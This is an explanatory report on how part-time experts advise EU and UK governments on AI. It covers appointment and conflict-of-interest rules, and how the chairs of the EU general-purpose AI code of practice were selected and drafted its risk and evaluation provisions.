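# Part-time expert roles advising the EU and UK governments on AI

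## What a part-time government adviser on AI is, and which rules apply

A part-time government adviser on AI is an outside expert who advises ministers or officials on artificial intelligence, or drafts documents for them, while keeping another job. Advisers come from universities, companies and charities. In the EU and the UK, they sit on expert panels, chair drafting groups or advise a single minister. They are not civil servants, usually have no employment contract with the government they advise, and cannot make decisions on its behalf.

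Governments turn to part-time advisers for knowledge that their own staff lack. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that government could not rely solely on the developers of advanced AI to assess its risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But people who know the field well tend to work in it. The UK Government accepts in its *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) that well-qualified professionals are likely to have some connection with the area on which they advise. Many of the rules therefore cover how advisers disclose such connections and when a conflict of interest requires them to stand aside from a discussion or decision (recusal).

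### In what capacity an adviser serves

Whether an outside job is a problem depends on the capacity in which the adviser serves. An adviser serving in a personal capacity must act independently and does not speak for any employer or interest group. A stakeholder representative presents the view of an organisation or an interest. The policy director of an AI company could be a good stakeholder representative but would be a doubtful choice to serve in a personal capacity.

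The European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts the members of its advisory groups into five types in its 2016 decision *establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups*. Type A members are individuals who serve in a personal capacity. Type B members are individuals who speak for a policy orientation shared by several stakeholder organisations. Type C members are organisations, such as companies, trade unions, universities and law firms. The other two types are member-state authorities and other public bodies, such as EU agencies. The code of practice for the UK's scientific committees is simpler. Members sit as individuals unless their terms state otherwise, even if they belong to a stakeholder group, and they must say when they are giving an organisation's view.

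Many panel members join by answering an open call, a public notice that invites anyone with the right qualifications to apply. A group's members may then elect its leader. For example, the European Commission says that members of the advisory forum under the EU's AI law elect their own co-chairs. A minister or a European Commissioner can also invite a particular person. Invitations are the hardest for outsiders to check, because there may be no other candidates to compare with the person chosen.

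### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU advisers covered here deal mostly with its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products.

Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models pose systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also place a model in the class if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.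 The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and request changes. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Outside experts chaired the groups that drafted the code. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates how those states apply the Act.

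Two other bodies bring in outsiders permanently. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The advisory forum has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia and advises the Commission and the AI Board on the AI Act as a whole.

### The EU's general rules for advisers

The European Commission's decision C(2016) 3301 of May 2016 covers far more than AI. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said the decision was the legal framework for the about 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups on its public register. It added that its departments remain fully independent in how they assess what the experts tell them. Joining a group therefore lets an expert be heard but doesn't guarantee influence.

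Commission departments must normally recruit individuals and organisations through public calls, which stay open for at least four weeks. They can depart from this in urgent cases or for overriding priorities. If they decide that a call is unsuitable for a particular group, they must choose members by objectively verifiable criteria and publish those criteria. The group's chair may be a Commission official, someone the Commission picks, or someone the members elect by simple majority. Departments also publish agendas and minutes, with exceptions for matters such as security and commercial secrets.

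Applicants for a seat in a personal capacity must submit a declaration of interests, a form that lists the jobs, funding, shares and family ties that could bias them. Officials then check for a conflict of interest, which the decision defines as any interest that may compromise the person's independence or that others could reasonably perceive as doing so. They consider the nature and size of the interest and how far it could sway the advice. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or impose restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. After consulting the stakeholders concerned, they can also appoint the applicant as the representative of a common interest, so a person too close to industry to serve as an independent expert can still join the same group openly.

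A weakness of this procedure is that the officials who run the group also, in principle, assess its members' interests, so the people who want an expert's help decide whether that expert is independent enough to give it. Publishing independent members' declarations on the public register offers some protection, although the Commission takes technical steps to keep them out of search-engine results. Members must also report any relevant change at once.

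Stakeholder representatives do not file such a declaration, because the interest they serve is already public. Instead, they or their employer must appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's list of those who seek to influence its institutions. The Commission suspends stakeholder members from its groups if they drop off the register.

Members are usually unpaid, though the Commission may reimburse their travel and subsistence. It can pay fees only to members who serve in a personal capacity, and only where a policy could not reach its objectives without their advice. The decision caps the fee at €450 for a full working day. The Commission must normally publish any payment above €15,000 for a task.

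Where an EU law creates an advisory body, that law's provisions override the 2016 decision. The AI Act created both the scientific panel and the advisory forum. A separate law, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, governs the panel, and the Act requires each panel expert to make a public declaration of interests. The forum's members vote on their own rules of procedure, though the forum appears in the same register as ordinary expert groups.

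The decision also doesn't cover a lone adviser to a Commissioner, because it applies only to consultative bodies that meet more than once. The Commission can engage such a person as a special adviser under the EU's employment rules for staff who are not permanent officials. An EU special adviser does have a contract and may keep other paid work. UK special advisers, by contrast, are political appointees who work for ministers as temporary civil servants.

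### Which UK department is responsible for AI

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on UK AI policy until July 2026. The government has since split its work among three other departments, and no single department now holds all of AI policy (UK Government, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). The government gave the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute (UK Government, *Machinery of Government changes*, fact sheet, 22 July 2026). The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced AI models.

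The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (the Department for Business and Trade until July) handles the more economic side of the government's AI work, including AI innovation, research computing and the government's AI growth zones. Narayan is a minister in both departments. The UK Government's page *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists "AI policy" under the business department and "AI Strategy" under the Cabinet Office, though the two are hard to separate in practice. The prime minister's AI Taskforce is also at the centre of government. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

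The Cabinet Office is therefore the closest to a lead department, though Parliament has to question both it and the business department. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed witnesses from the institute, the Cabinet Office and the business department for a hearing on 13 October 2026. This split between departments matters to outside advisers because UK rules leave much to the sponsoring department, including whether to pay them.

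### The UK's general rules for advisers

The most general UK standard is the Seven Principles of Public Life: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. These cover how people should behave, while more specific codes cover recruitment and pay. They are also called the Nolan Principles, after Lord Nolan, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life when it wrote them. John Major set up the committee as prime minister after the "cash for questions" scandal in the House of Commons, as the committee explains in *The Nolan Principles* (2024). The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the committee on 13 October 2025 and took over the principles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *New watchdog takes over from Committee on Standards in Public Life*. A bill still before Parliament in July 2026 would require all public bodies to adopt codes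 of ethics based on the principles, as Markson reported in *Ethics watchdog to help public bodies develop culture of 'everyday selflessness'* (2026).

Which code applies depends on how the government creates the post. The strictest is the Cabinet Office's *Governance Code on Public Appointments* (current version 30 October 2025). It covers chairs, board members and some committee members at bodies named in an Order in Council, a form of government order. Departments must advertise these posts openly. A panel with at least one independent member decides which candidates are good enough, and the minister chooses among them. Candidates declare possible conflicts of interest when they apply and discuss them at interview. A conflict does not bar them if the department can manage it. The minister sets the pay at the start.

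Even here, ministers can appoint someone whom the panel judged unsuitable or, in exceptional cases, hold no competition. They must first consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, an independent regulator, and then justify the choice in public. The commissioner's website (Commissioner for Public Appointments, 2026) lists breaches of the code by name.

The 2021 code of practice, which the government last updated on 19 March 2024, covers expert committees on science and technology. The code is guidance, so a committee may depart from parts of it if the secretariat records why. Committees not covered by the Order in Council should still recruit through an open and fair process. Members consider whether the public would reasonably think that an interest might influence them. Their declarations of interests appear on the committee's web page, and they withdraw from discussions where they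 have a conflict of interest. The sponsoring department decides whether and how much to pay them.

A minister who wants to appoint a particular person can make a direct ministerial appointment, which falls outside the regulated process. For years departments followed an internal note on such appointments. Thomas-Symonds (2025) said in *Ministers*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government first published guidance on 30 October 2025. The current version, the UK Government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), dates from June 2026.

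These roles usually last less than 18 months and can be extended by up to 18 more. They suit a review, a campaign on one subject or specialist advice to a minister. The minister may choose someone without open competition, though officials should try to find several candidates, and the prime minister's office must be told of the choice before it is announced. Every candidate completes a declaration of interests. For higher-risk roles, a senior official also interviews the candidate about conflicts of interest, and the department's top civil servant reports the risks to the secretary of state. A role counts as higher-risk if, for example, it concerns a controversial policy or is unusually close to ministerial decisions. An AI adviser to a prime minister would very probably qualify.

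Appointees receive a letter of engagement, not an employment contract. The post is unpaid by default, apart from expenses, but the department's top official can approve a reasonable fee. Under the model letter, appointees must tell the department before taking on other work and must leave any discussion in which they have a financial interest. The minister can dismiss them without notice.

Departments must announce each appointment with its terms of reference, and the announcement should include the expected time commitment, the end date and any pay. They need not publish the declaration of interests, because the model letter leaves that to the department. This is a gap compared with the rules for scientific committees and for the Commission's independent experts, since a direct appointee may work much closer to decision-makers than either. The government also undertook in July 2023 to have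 departments publish annual lists of direct appointments, but this went unmet for a time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had found no lists when it wrote.

Under the same guidance, people who sit on working groups and departmental task forces may not need a formal relationship with the government. Each department decides when a "light touch" is enough.

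## How the chairs of the EU's general-purpose AI code were chosen and how they worked

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice on general-purpose AI models but did not specify who would write it. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting, and allows it to invite providers, the companies that develop the models, to participate. The article mentions independent experts only in a list of those who "may support the process". The AI Office appointed 13 such experts to lead four working groups, and these experts wrote the code.

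This was new for the EU, where companies and their associations had drafted the earlier codes of conduct on data protection and online platforms. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an opinion piece from a few weeks before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer traced the idea to the EU's code on disinformation, where officials had pressed the companies to accept an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer expected the new chairs to have a lot of influence as "de facto pen holders".

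### The call and the selection

The AI Office opened recruitment on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, and closed it on 25 August. Applicants had 26 days, slightly less than the four weeks that the Commission's 2016 decision normally requires for expert groups. That minimum may not have applied, because the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) is based on Article 56 of the Act and does not mention the 2016 decision.

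The same call recruited the plenary, the large assembly that would comment on drafts. Companies, trade associations, civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations could join the plenary, but only academics and other independent experts could apply to lead a working group. These experts took part as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions, and did not need a presence in the EU. Civil society groups did need one, and companies had to show existing or planned operations there.

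The AI Office assessed applicants to be chairs on their expertise, independence and ability to do the job. Publications, academic posts or research projects in any of the four groups' subjects counted as evidence of expertise. Applicants could show ability through experience of moderating large discussions or summarising submissions from many parties, and they had to be available for weekly work from September 2024 to April 2025. When the European Commission (2024) announced the appointments on 30 September, it added geographical diversity and gender balance to the criteria. It did not say how many people had applied.

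A week before the announcement, three members of the European Parliament from different political groups, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate code in so little time. Kroet reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (2024) that the Commission had not replied by the day it named the chairs. Bertuzzi wrote in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (2024) that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja HAHN* includes a question on the appointments dated 5 December 2024, three weeks after the first draft of the code came out.

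### The 13 chairs and vice-chairs

The table gives each person's nationality and main post as the Commission listed them in September 2024.

| Working group | Role | Name | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Co-chair (transparency) | Nuria Oliver (Spain) | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| | Co-chair (copyright) | Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
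| | Vice-chair (transparency) | Rishi Bommasani (US) | Society lead, Stanford Center for Research on Models |
| | Vice-chair (copyright) | Céline Castets-Renard (France) | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Chair | Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| | Vice-chair | Marta Ziosi (Italy) | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
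| | Vice-chair | Alexander Zacherl (Germany) | Independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Chair | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| | Vice-chair | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany) | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
| | Vice-chair | Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Chair | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Fellow, Stanford University |
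| | Vice-chair | Markus Anderljung (Sweden) | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security |
| | Vice-chair | Anka Reuel (Germany) | PhD candidate, Stanford University |

Most of the chairs came from computer science or AI governance. Only Peukert and Castets-Renard, who handled copyright, were lawyers. Several had worked in or near government. Schaake was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, and Anderljung had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. Rajkumar had advised the UK's technology secretary and co-founded the AI Safety Institute, where Zacherl helped build the technical team.

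The 13 stayed to the end, but their division of the work changed. The AI Office had intended one chair to coordinate all four groups and merge their drafts, but it never appointed one. Transparency and copyright, which had shared a working group, became separate chapters, while the three groups on systemic risk produced a single chapter on safety and security. Each of the final code's three chapters had a different set of authors, with two law professors responsible for the one on copyright.

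### How they drafted the code

The chairs started from a written consultation that the AI Office had opened alongside the call. It closed on 18 September 2024 with almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September. Like almost all the meetings, it took place online. On 23 October the chairs and vice-chairs held their first workshop with providers alone. Providers met separately because they were the code's main addressees, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024).

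The 36-page first draft came out on 14 November, just over six weeks after the chairs were appointed. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November and the plenary met on 22 November, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, The Internet of Things' repost of the official notice.

Each later round went much the same way. The AI Office published a draft, the working groups met to discuss it, and the chairs met separately with the providers. Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks. The chairs and vice-chairs then went through the comments and rewrote the text. They also briefed the AI Board and members of the European Parliament.

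The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs had about three weeks between the end of the normal comment period and the release of the 66-page second draft on 19 December. During that time, they briefed the AI Board on 10 December and were invited to Parliament the next day, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The working groups met to discuss the second draft in the week of 13 January 2025. Workshops with providers and a meeting with an AI Board subgroup followed a week later, and the round ended with a plenary on 27 January.

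The third draft came on 11 March, nearly a month late, and participants had until 30 March to respond. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chairs would need more time for consultation and for discussion among themselves. The AI Office had planned to present the final version in April, but the Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the rules on general-purpose models took effect.

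Political pressure on the drafters was rising by then. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. Bertuzzi, who covered the process for the news service MLex, told Jahangir in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025) that the drafters had been under "immense political pressure". Bertuzzi also blamed the AI Act for setting unrealistic deadlines, and noted that other documents due under it were late too.

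The plenary's size limited what anyone could contribute in a meeting. Each working group had about 300 participants, and only ten pre-selected people could speak at each session, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The rest could answer polls or use an online tool to submit questions and vote for their favourites. Officials normally took the ten most popular questions, but attendees told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, for its report *Coded for Privileged Access*, that officials sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants had no chat function and could not unmute themselves.

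Most of the 1,000 therefore contributed mainly through written comments, which they submitted in a survey. In the form that ACT (2024), a technology trade association, completed on the first draft, the AI Office told respondents to copy anything in their attachments into the main text boxes so that the relevant chairs would engage with it.

The AI Office managed the schedule, gave the 13 chairs legal advice and worked with them to keep the text consistent, sometimes together with the Commission's copyright unit. It kept responsibility for the politically delicate template that companies must use to summarise their training data.

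### Hours, pay and staff

In the call, the AI Office told applicants to expect "weekly time commitments and intensive working periods" but didn't say how many hours this meant or how the load would differ between chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs and vice-chairs had agreed to be available until April 2025 but finished in July.

Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* is the best evidence of one chair's workload. It records 34 outside meetings and talks between 8 November 2024 and 27 June 2025, about one a week, not counting the plenaries and workshops that the Commission hosted. Ten of them took place between 16 January and 13 February, when Peukert was discussing the second draft with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Getty Images and a German news agency, among others. In the last week of June, Peukert met separately with the governments of Germany, Italy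 and Finland about the final version. The list does not cover the time spent reading submissions and drafting, which must have been far longer. Copyright, Peukert's subject, was among the most disputed, so Peukert may have had more meetings than other chairs.

The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid. The Commission's general rules allow fees for independent experts in exceptional cases, but the call ruled out payment for everyone involved. A professor can often count such work as part of the job. That is harder for PhD candidates, of whom the group had two, and for self-employed people, of whom it had one. Unpaid work on this scale favours applicants whose institutions will support it, and the AI Office had no way to compensate the others.

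The AI Office and a team of outside contractors supported the chairs. The AI Office awarded the support contract to two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications and collected questions ahead of meetings. The contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

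### The conflict-of-interest rules for chairs

Under the call, chairs and vice-chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity. They had to commit to acting in the public interest and, when they applied, had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the code.

On paper this test was stricter than the one for ordinary expert groups, which can admit an expert with a conflict. But the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations, whereas publication is mandatory for ordinary groups. The call had no procedure for recusal, for interests that arose during the drafting, or for jobs that chairs might take afterwards. The AI Office also judged the independence of the people it had picked, a weakness the general rules share.

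The September announcement included biographies but no declarations. It said that Zacherl had once worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but it included nothing about anyone's shareholdings and little about who funded their research. It therefore gave outsiders little basis for assessing whether the 13 met the test.

All the chairs also signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after the code's publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. This can protect frank discussion, but it also makes it hard for the chairs to answer critics or describe how officials and companies dealt with them. Peukert's list of meetings shows that some openness was still possible.

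### Disputes over nationality, expertise and access

One complaint was that the chairs were not all EU citizens and did not all work at EU institutions. MediaLaws linked this to a debate over foreign influence on the EU's democratic processes. Ten of the 13 chairs were EU nationals, but eight held their main post in the US, the UK or Canada, three of them at Stanford.

Before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer had argued for including foreign experts because many leading specialists in AI safety were based outside the EU and Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. They also thought that well-known international names would make it easier for non-EU companies to accept the code, though they still wanted strong EU representation. Their argument answers the worry about competence better than the worry about accountability. But the chairs could not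 put the code into effect without a positive assessment from the AI Office and the AI Board, which limited any foreign influence.

A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) objected to the chairs' qualifications, arguing that many of the academics had no legal training or experience of writing technical standards, yet companies would later have to treat their text as a measure of compliance. The point about legal training is fair, since 11 of the 13 were not lawyers, though they had legal advice from the AI Office. The contributor overstated the case in claiming that the drafting went ahead without input from Parliament or oversight from member states, since the chairs met both. But member states did have little influence, partly because the AI Board's group on general-purpose models only began work at the end of 2024.

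The sharpest dispute was about who could talk to the chairs. Providers had their own workshops at every stage, while everyone else had the crowded plenary and working-group sessions. Corporate Europe Observatory, investigating with the German group LobbyControl, counted 15 US companies among those reportedly invited to the workshops, nearly half the total. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws says they never had one, but the participant's account is more specific.

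The Commission denied that technology companies had greater access, which is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops in its own timetable. A better defence is that the law treats the two groups differently. Under Article 56, providers may participate in the drafting and others may support it, and providers are the ones who have to comply. The chairs were also free to meet anyone who asked. Peukert's list includes rightsholders, academics and a digital-rights foundation, although at least nine of its 34 entries are meetings with companies that develop or distribute AI models.

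The criticism about minutes is harder for the AI Office to answer. In the call, it had promised to make the provider workshops transparent, for example by sharing minutes with the whole plenary. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received any. If so, most of the plenary could not tell which changes the companies had asked for, or reply to their arguments. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) was more favourable to the code as a whole, but it also recommended that the AI Office report on the process, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with corporate lobbying.

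### The complaint about the consultancies

The most detailed conflict-of-interest complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that all three contractors had ties to companies the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when the firm was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which sells services built on the models of several large providers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

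The two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera on 4 June 2025. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) that the groups relied on the Commission's tender terms, which excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work. Wavestone had declined to tell the groups what it did for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS had not responded. The Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions either, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

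Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, was more cautious. The Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and a commercial tie is not automatically a conflict of interest. Demmke thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and he wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether anyone had checked.

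A contractor has little power over the content of a code when it collects questions and sends out invitations, but it has more when it summarises hundreds of comments, because a point left out of a summary may never reach the chairs. The 13 chairs were part-time volunteers with three weeks to produce a new draft. There is no public evidence that the contractors slanted anything. But the chairs were unpaid and had to declare their interests, while paid firms with clients in the industry handled part of the material the chairs relied on.

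Within months, the AI Office used the same model for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. It sought chairs in autumn 2025, with two working groups instead of four and about ten months for the work (European Commission, 2025). The terms were nearly the same. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* lists weekly commitments, intensive periods, no pay, and declarations of interests that the office might publish. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The Commission published the code in June 2026.

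## What the chairs decided in the code, and what others decided

Unlike the groups that draft European technical standards, the chairs of the general-purpose AI code did not need consensus. They could adopt rules that many participants opposed, and sometimes did. But the code would have no legal effect unless the AI Office and the AI Board judged it adequate, and little practical effect unless companies signed it, so the chairs had to write something all three would accept.

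The successive drafts are the best evidence of who decided what. In the second draft, the chairs explained what they had changed and whose objections they were answering. Two disputed parts of the code, the list of systemic risks and the rule on external evaluation of models, are especially useful to follow.

### The list of systemic risks

The AI Act defines systemic risk only in general terms. The risk must be specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 56, the code should help identify these risks, so the chairs had to propose which ones companies should always assess.

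The chairs listed six systemic risks in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and asked participants what should make a risk systemic and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Five weeks later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they cut the list to five and published their criteria. These included whether the harm could spread quickly or be irreversible, whether major international reports recognised the risk, and whether a model's developer could assess it. The chairs put child sexual abuse material, privacy violations and major accidents on a secondary list, which companies had to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

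| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control over AI | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed |
| Use of AI to automate AI research | Listed | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Not listed separately |
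| Manipulation | Listed, together with disinformation | Limited to large-scale, harmful manipulation | Listed as harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

The AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the code. In a box it added to the second draft, it pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the AI Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the code. It suggested that the list might fit better in its own guidelines.

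The list stayed in the code, but the AI Office kept final authority over how to interpret it. Under the final version of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

The biggest change to the list came in the third draft, when the chairs moved fundamental rights to the secondary list. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that other companies build many different products on a general-purpose model, often without its developer's knowledge, and should therefore be responsible for any that infringe people's rights. Civil society groups criticised the change as a downgrading of fundamental rights.

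The chairs' reasoning works better for some rights than for others. A developer may not know that a customer is using its model for unlawful surveillance. But in the second draft, the chairs had traced large-scale discrimination to tendencies in the model itself, which could pass into many products at once. The developer is often best placed to find such a fault.

The final code specifies four risks, which the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess these for every model covered by the chapter. They must also list other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, study the nature and sources of these risks, and decide which are systemic. In doing so, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

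Gilbert + Tobin describe the code's treatment of discrimination as splitting the difference. A company must consider discrimination, but it makes the first judgement on whether its own model poses a systemic risk of it. Critics of the third draft got a required procedure, but discrimination did not return to the main list of risks.

### External evaluation of models

The chairs started with a broad rule on outside testing. Their first draft would have had companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office or other outside evaluators, before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs asked when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and how the code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

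According to the chairs' explanation in the second draft, providers complained that external assessment could be needlessly burdensome and that there were few established evaluators. They also feared that the rule would become a system of approval before release. Some respondents wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than the chairs had proposed.

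The chairs kept the requirement for outside assessment before release but narrowed it. A company would need outside assessors only for systemic risks where it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith search, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

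Few respondents objected to testing after release. The chairs added details on a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish outside researchers who test a model in good faith. They also suggested performance indicators, such as giving researchers access within 30 days of a request, but the third draft no longer included these indicators.

The third draft still included external evaluation, as the trade association techUK (2025) noted. Industry lobbyists objected that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, and said the code should make clear that external testing was voluntary. This was one of the clearest examples of industry's wider complaint that the drafts went beyond the law.

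The complaint has some force. If the Act lets companies choose between two methods, a code that normally requires one of them is stricter than the Act. The chairs answered that their rule followed from their reading of recital 114, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. A more general answer is that signing is voluntary. A company can show compliance in another way, although it then loses the advantages that the Commission offers signatories.

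The final code kept the requirement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, summarises it as requiring assessment by qualified independent evaluators unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safety measures.

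The final code requires outside evaluation by default, whereas the second draft required it only under certain conditions. The practical difference may be small, because both versions let a company avoid it on similar grounds. Still, the chairs kept a requirement that part of industry wanted to make voluntary.

### What companies and rightsholders gained

Companies had more success in limiting what they must tell the AI Office and when. The first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report it used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and could harm internal decision-making, for instance because legal departments might require staff to get approval before researching a risk. The chairs dropped the rule and instead asked companies to include the reasoning behind their decisions.

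The chairs also changed the deadline for the report. Companies were originally to send it before making the decision it concerned. They worried that this implied they needed permission to release a model, so the chairs moved the deadline to the release itself and encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. This gives the AI Office less chance to raise concerns before the public can use a model.

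Some changes in the second draft did not favour companies. At the request of various stakeholders, the chairs spelled out the main duties under the EU's whistleblowing directive. They also encouraged companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents.

These explanations confirm that providers' objections led to several concessions, which is relevant to the complaint that companies had privileged access to the chairs. They do not show whether the separate provider workshops led to those concessions, because providers, like everyone else, could make the same points in written comments. The case for listening to providers is that they know their own models best. But this also makes it hard for others to check a provider's claim that a rule is unworkable, which is a good reason to publish what providers asked for.

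The copyright chapter was a compromise too. It contains five of the final code's 40 measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). In the first draft, the chairs pointed companies to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List as one way to keep their web crawlers, the programs that collect online material, away from pirate sites. The final rule covers sites recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The law firm Freshfields notes that the chairs added the words "at the time of web-crawling", which should protect a company if a site is recognised as infringing only after it was crawled.

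Rightsholders also gained from the final changes. Developers of open-source models must now warn users against uses that infringe copyright. Companies must also respect certain technical signals by which rightsholders opt out of having their work used. These include protocols adopted by standards bodies and other state-of-the-art ones that rightsholders widely use, as long as companies can implement them.

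### Between the third draft and the final text

When the third draft came out in March 2025, the Commission said the next round would be the last and expected the final code in May. The chairs planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, in addition to those for providers and member states, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Written and oral exchanges continued, but the AI Office did not publish another version before the final text in July, so most participants could not comment on the last changes.

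Those changes angered some members of the European Parliament. A group that included Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The group also objected to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. In a letter, Voss asked how the Commission could think due process was safeguarded when it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes.

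The chairs had met members of Parliament in every drafting round. Both accounts can be true if the members discussed the published drafts but did not see the late changes. Opinion in Parliament was also less hostile than the letter suggests, because leading members described the final code as a compromise that kept core protections.

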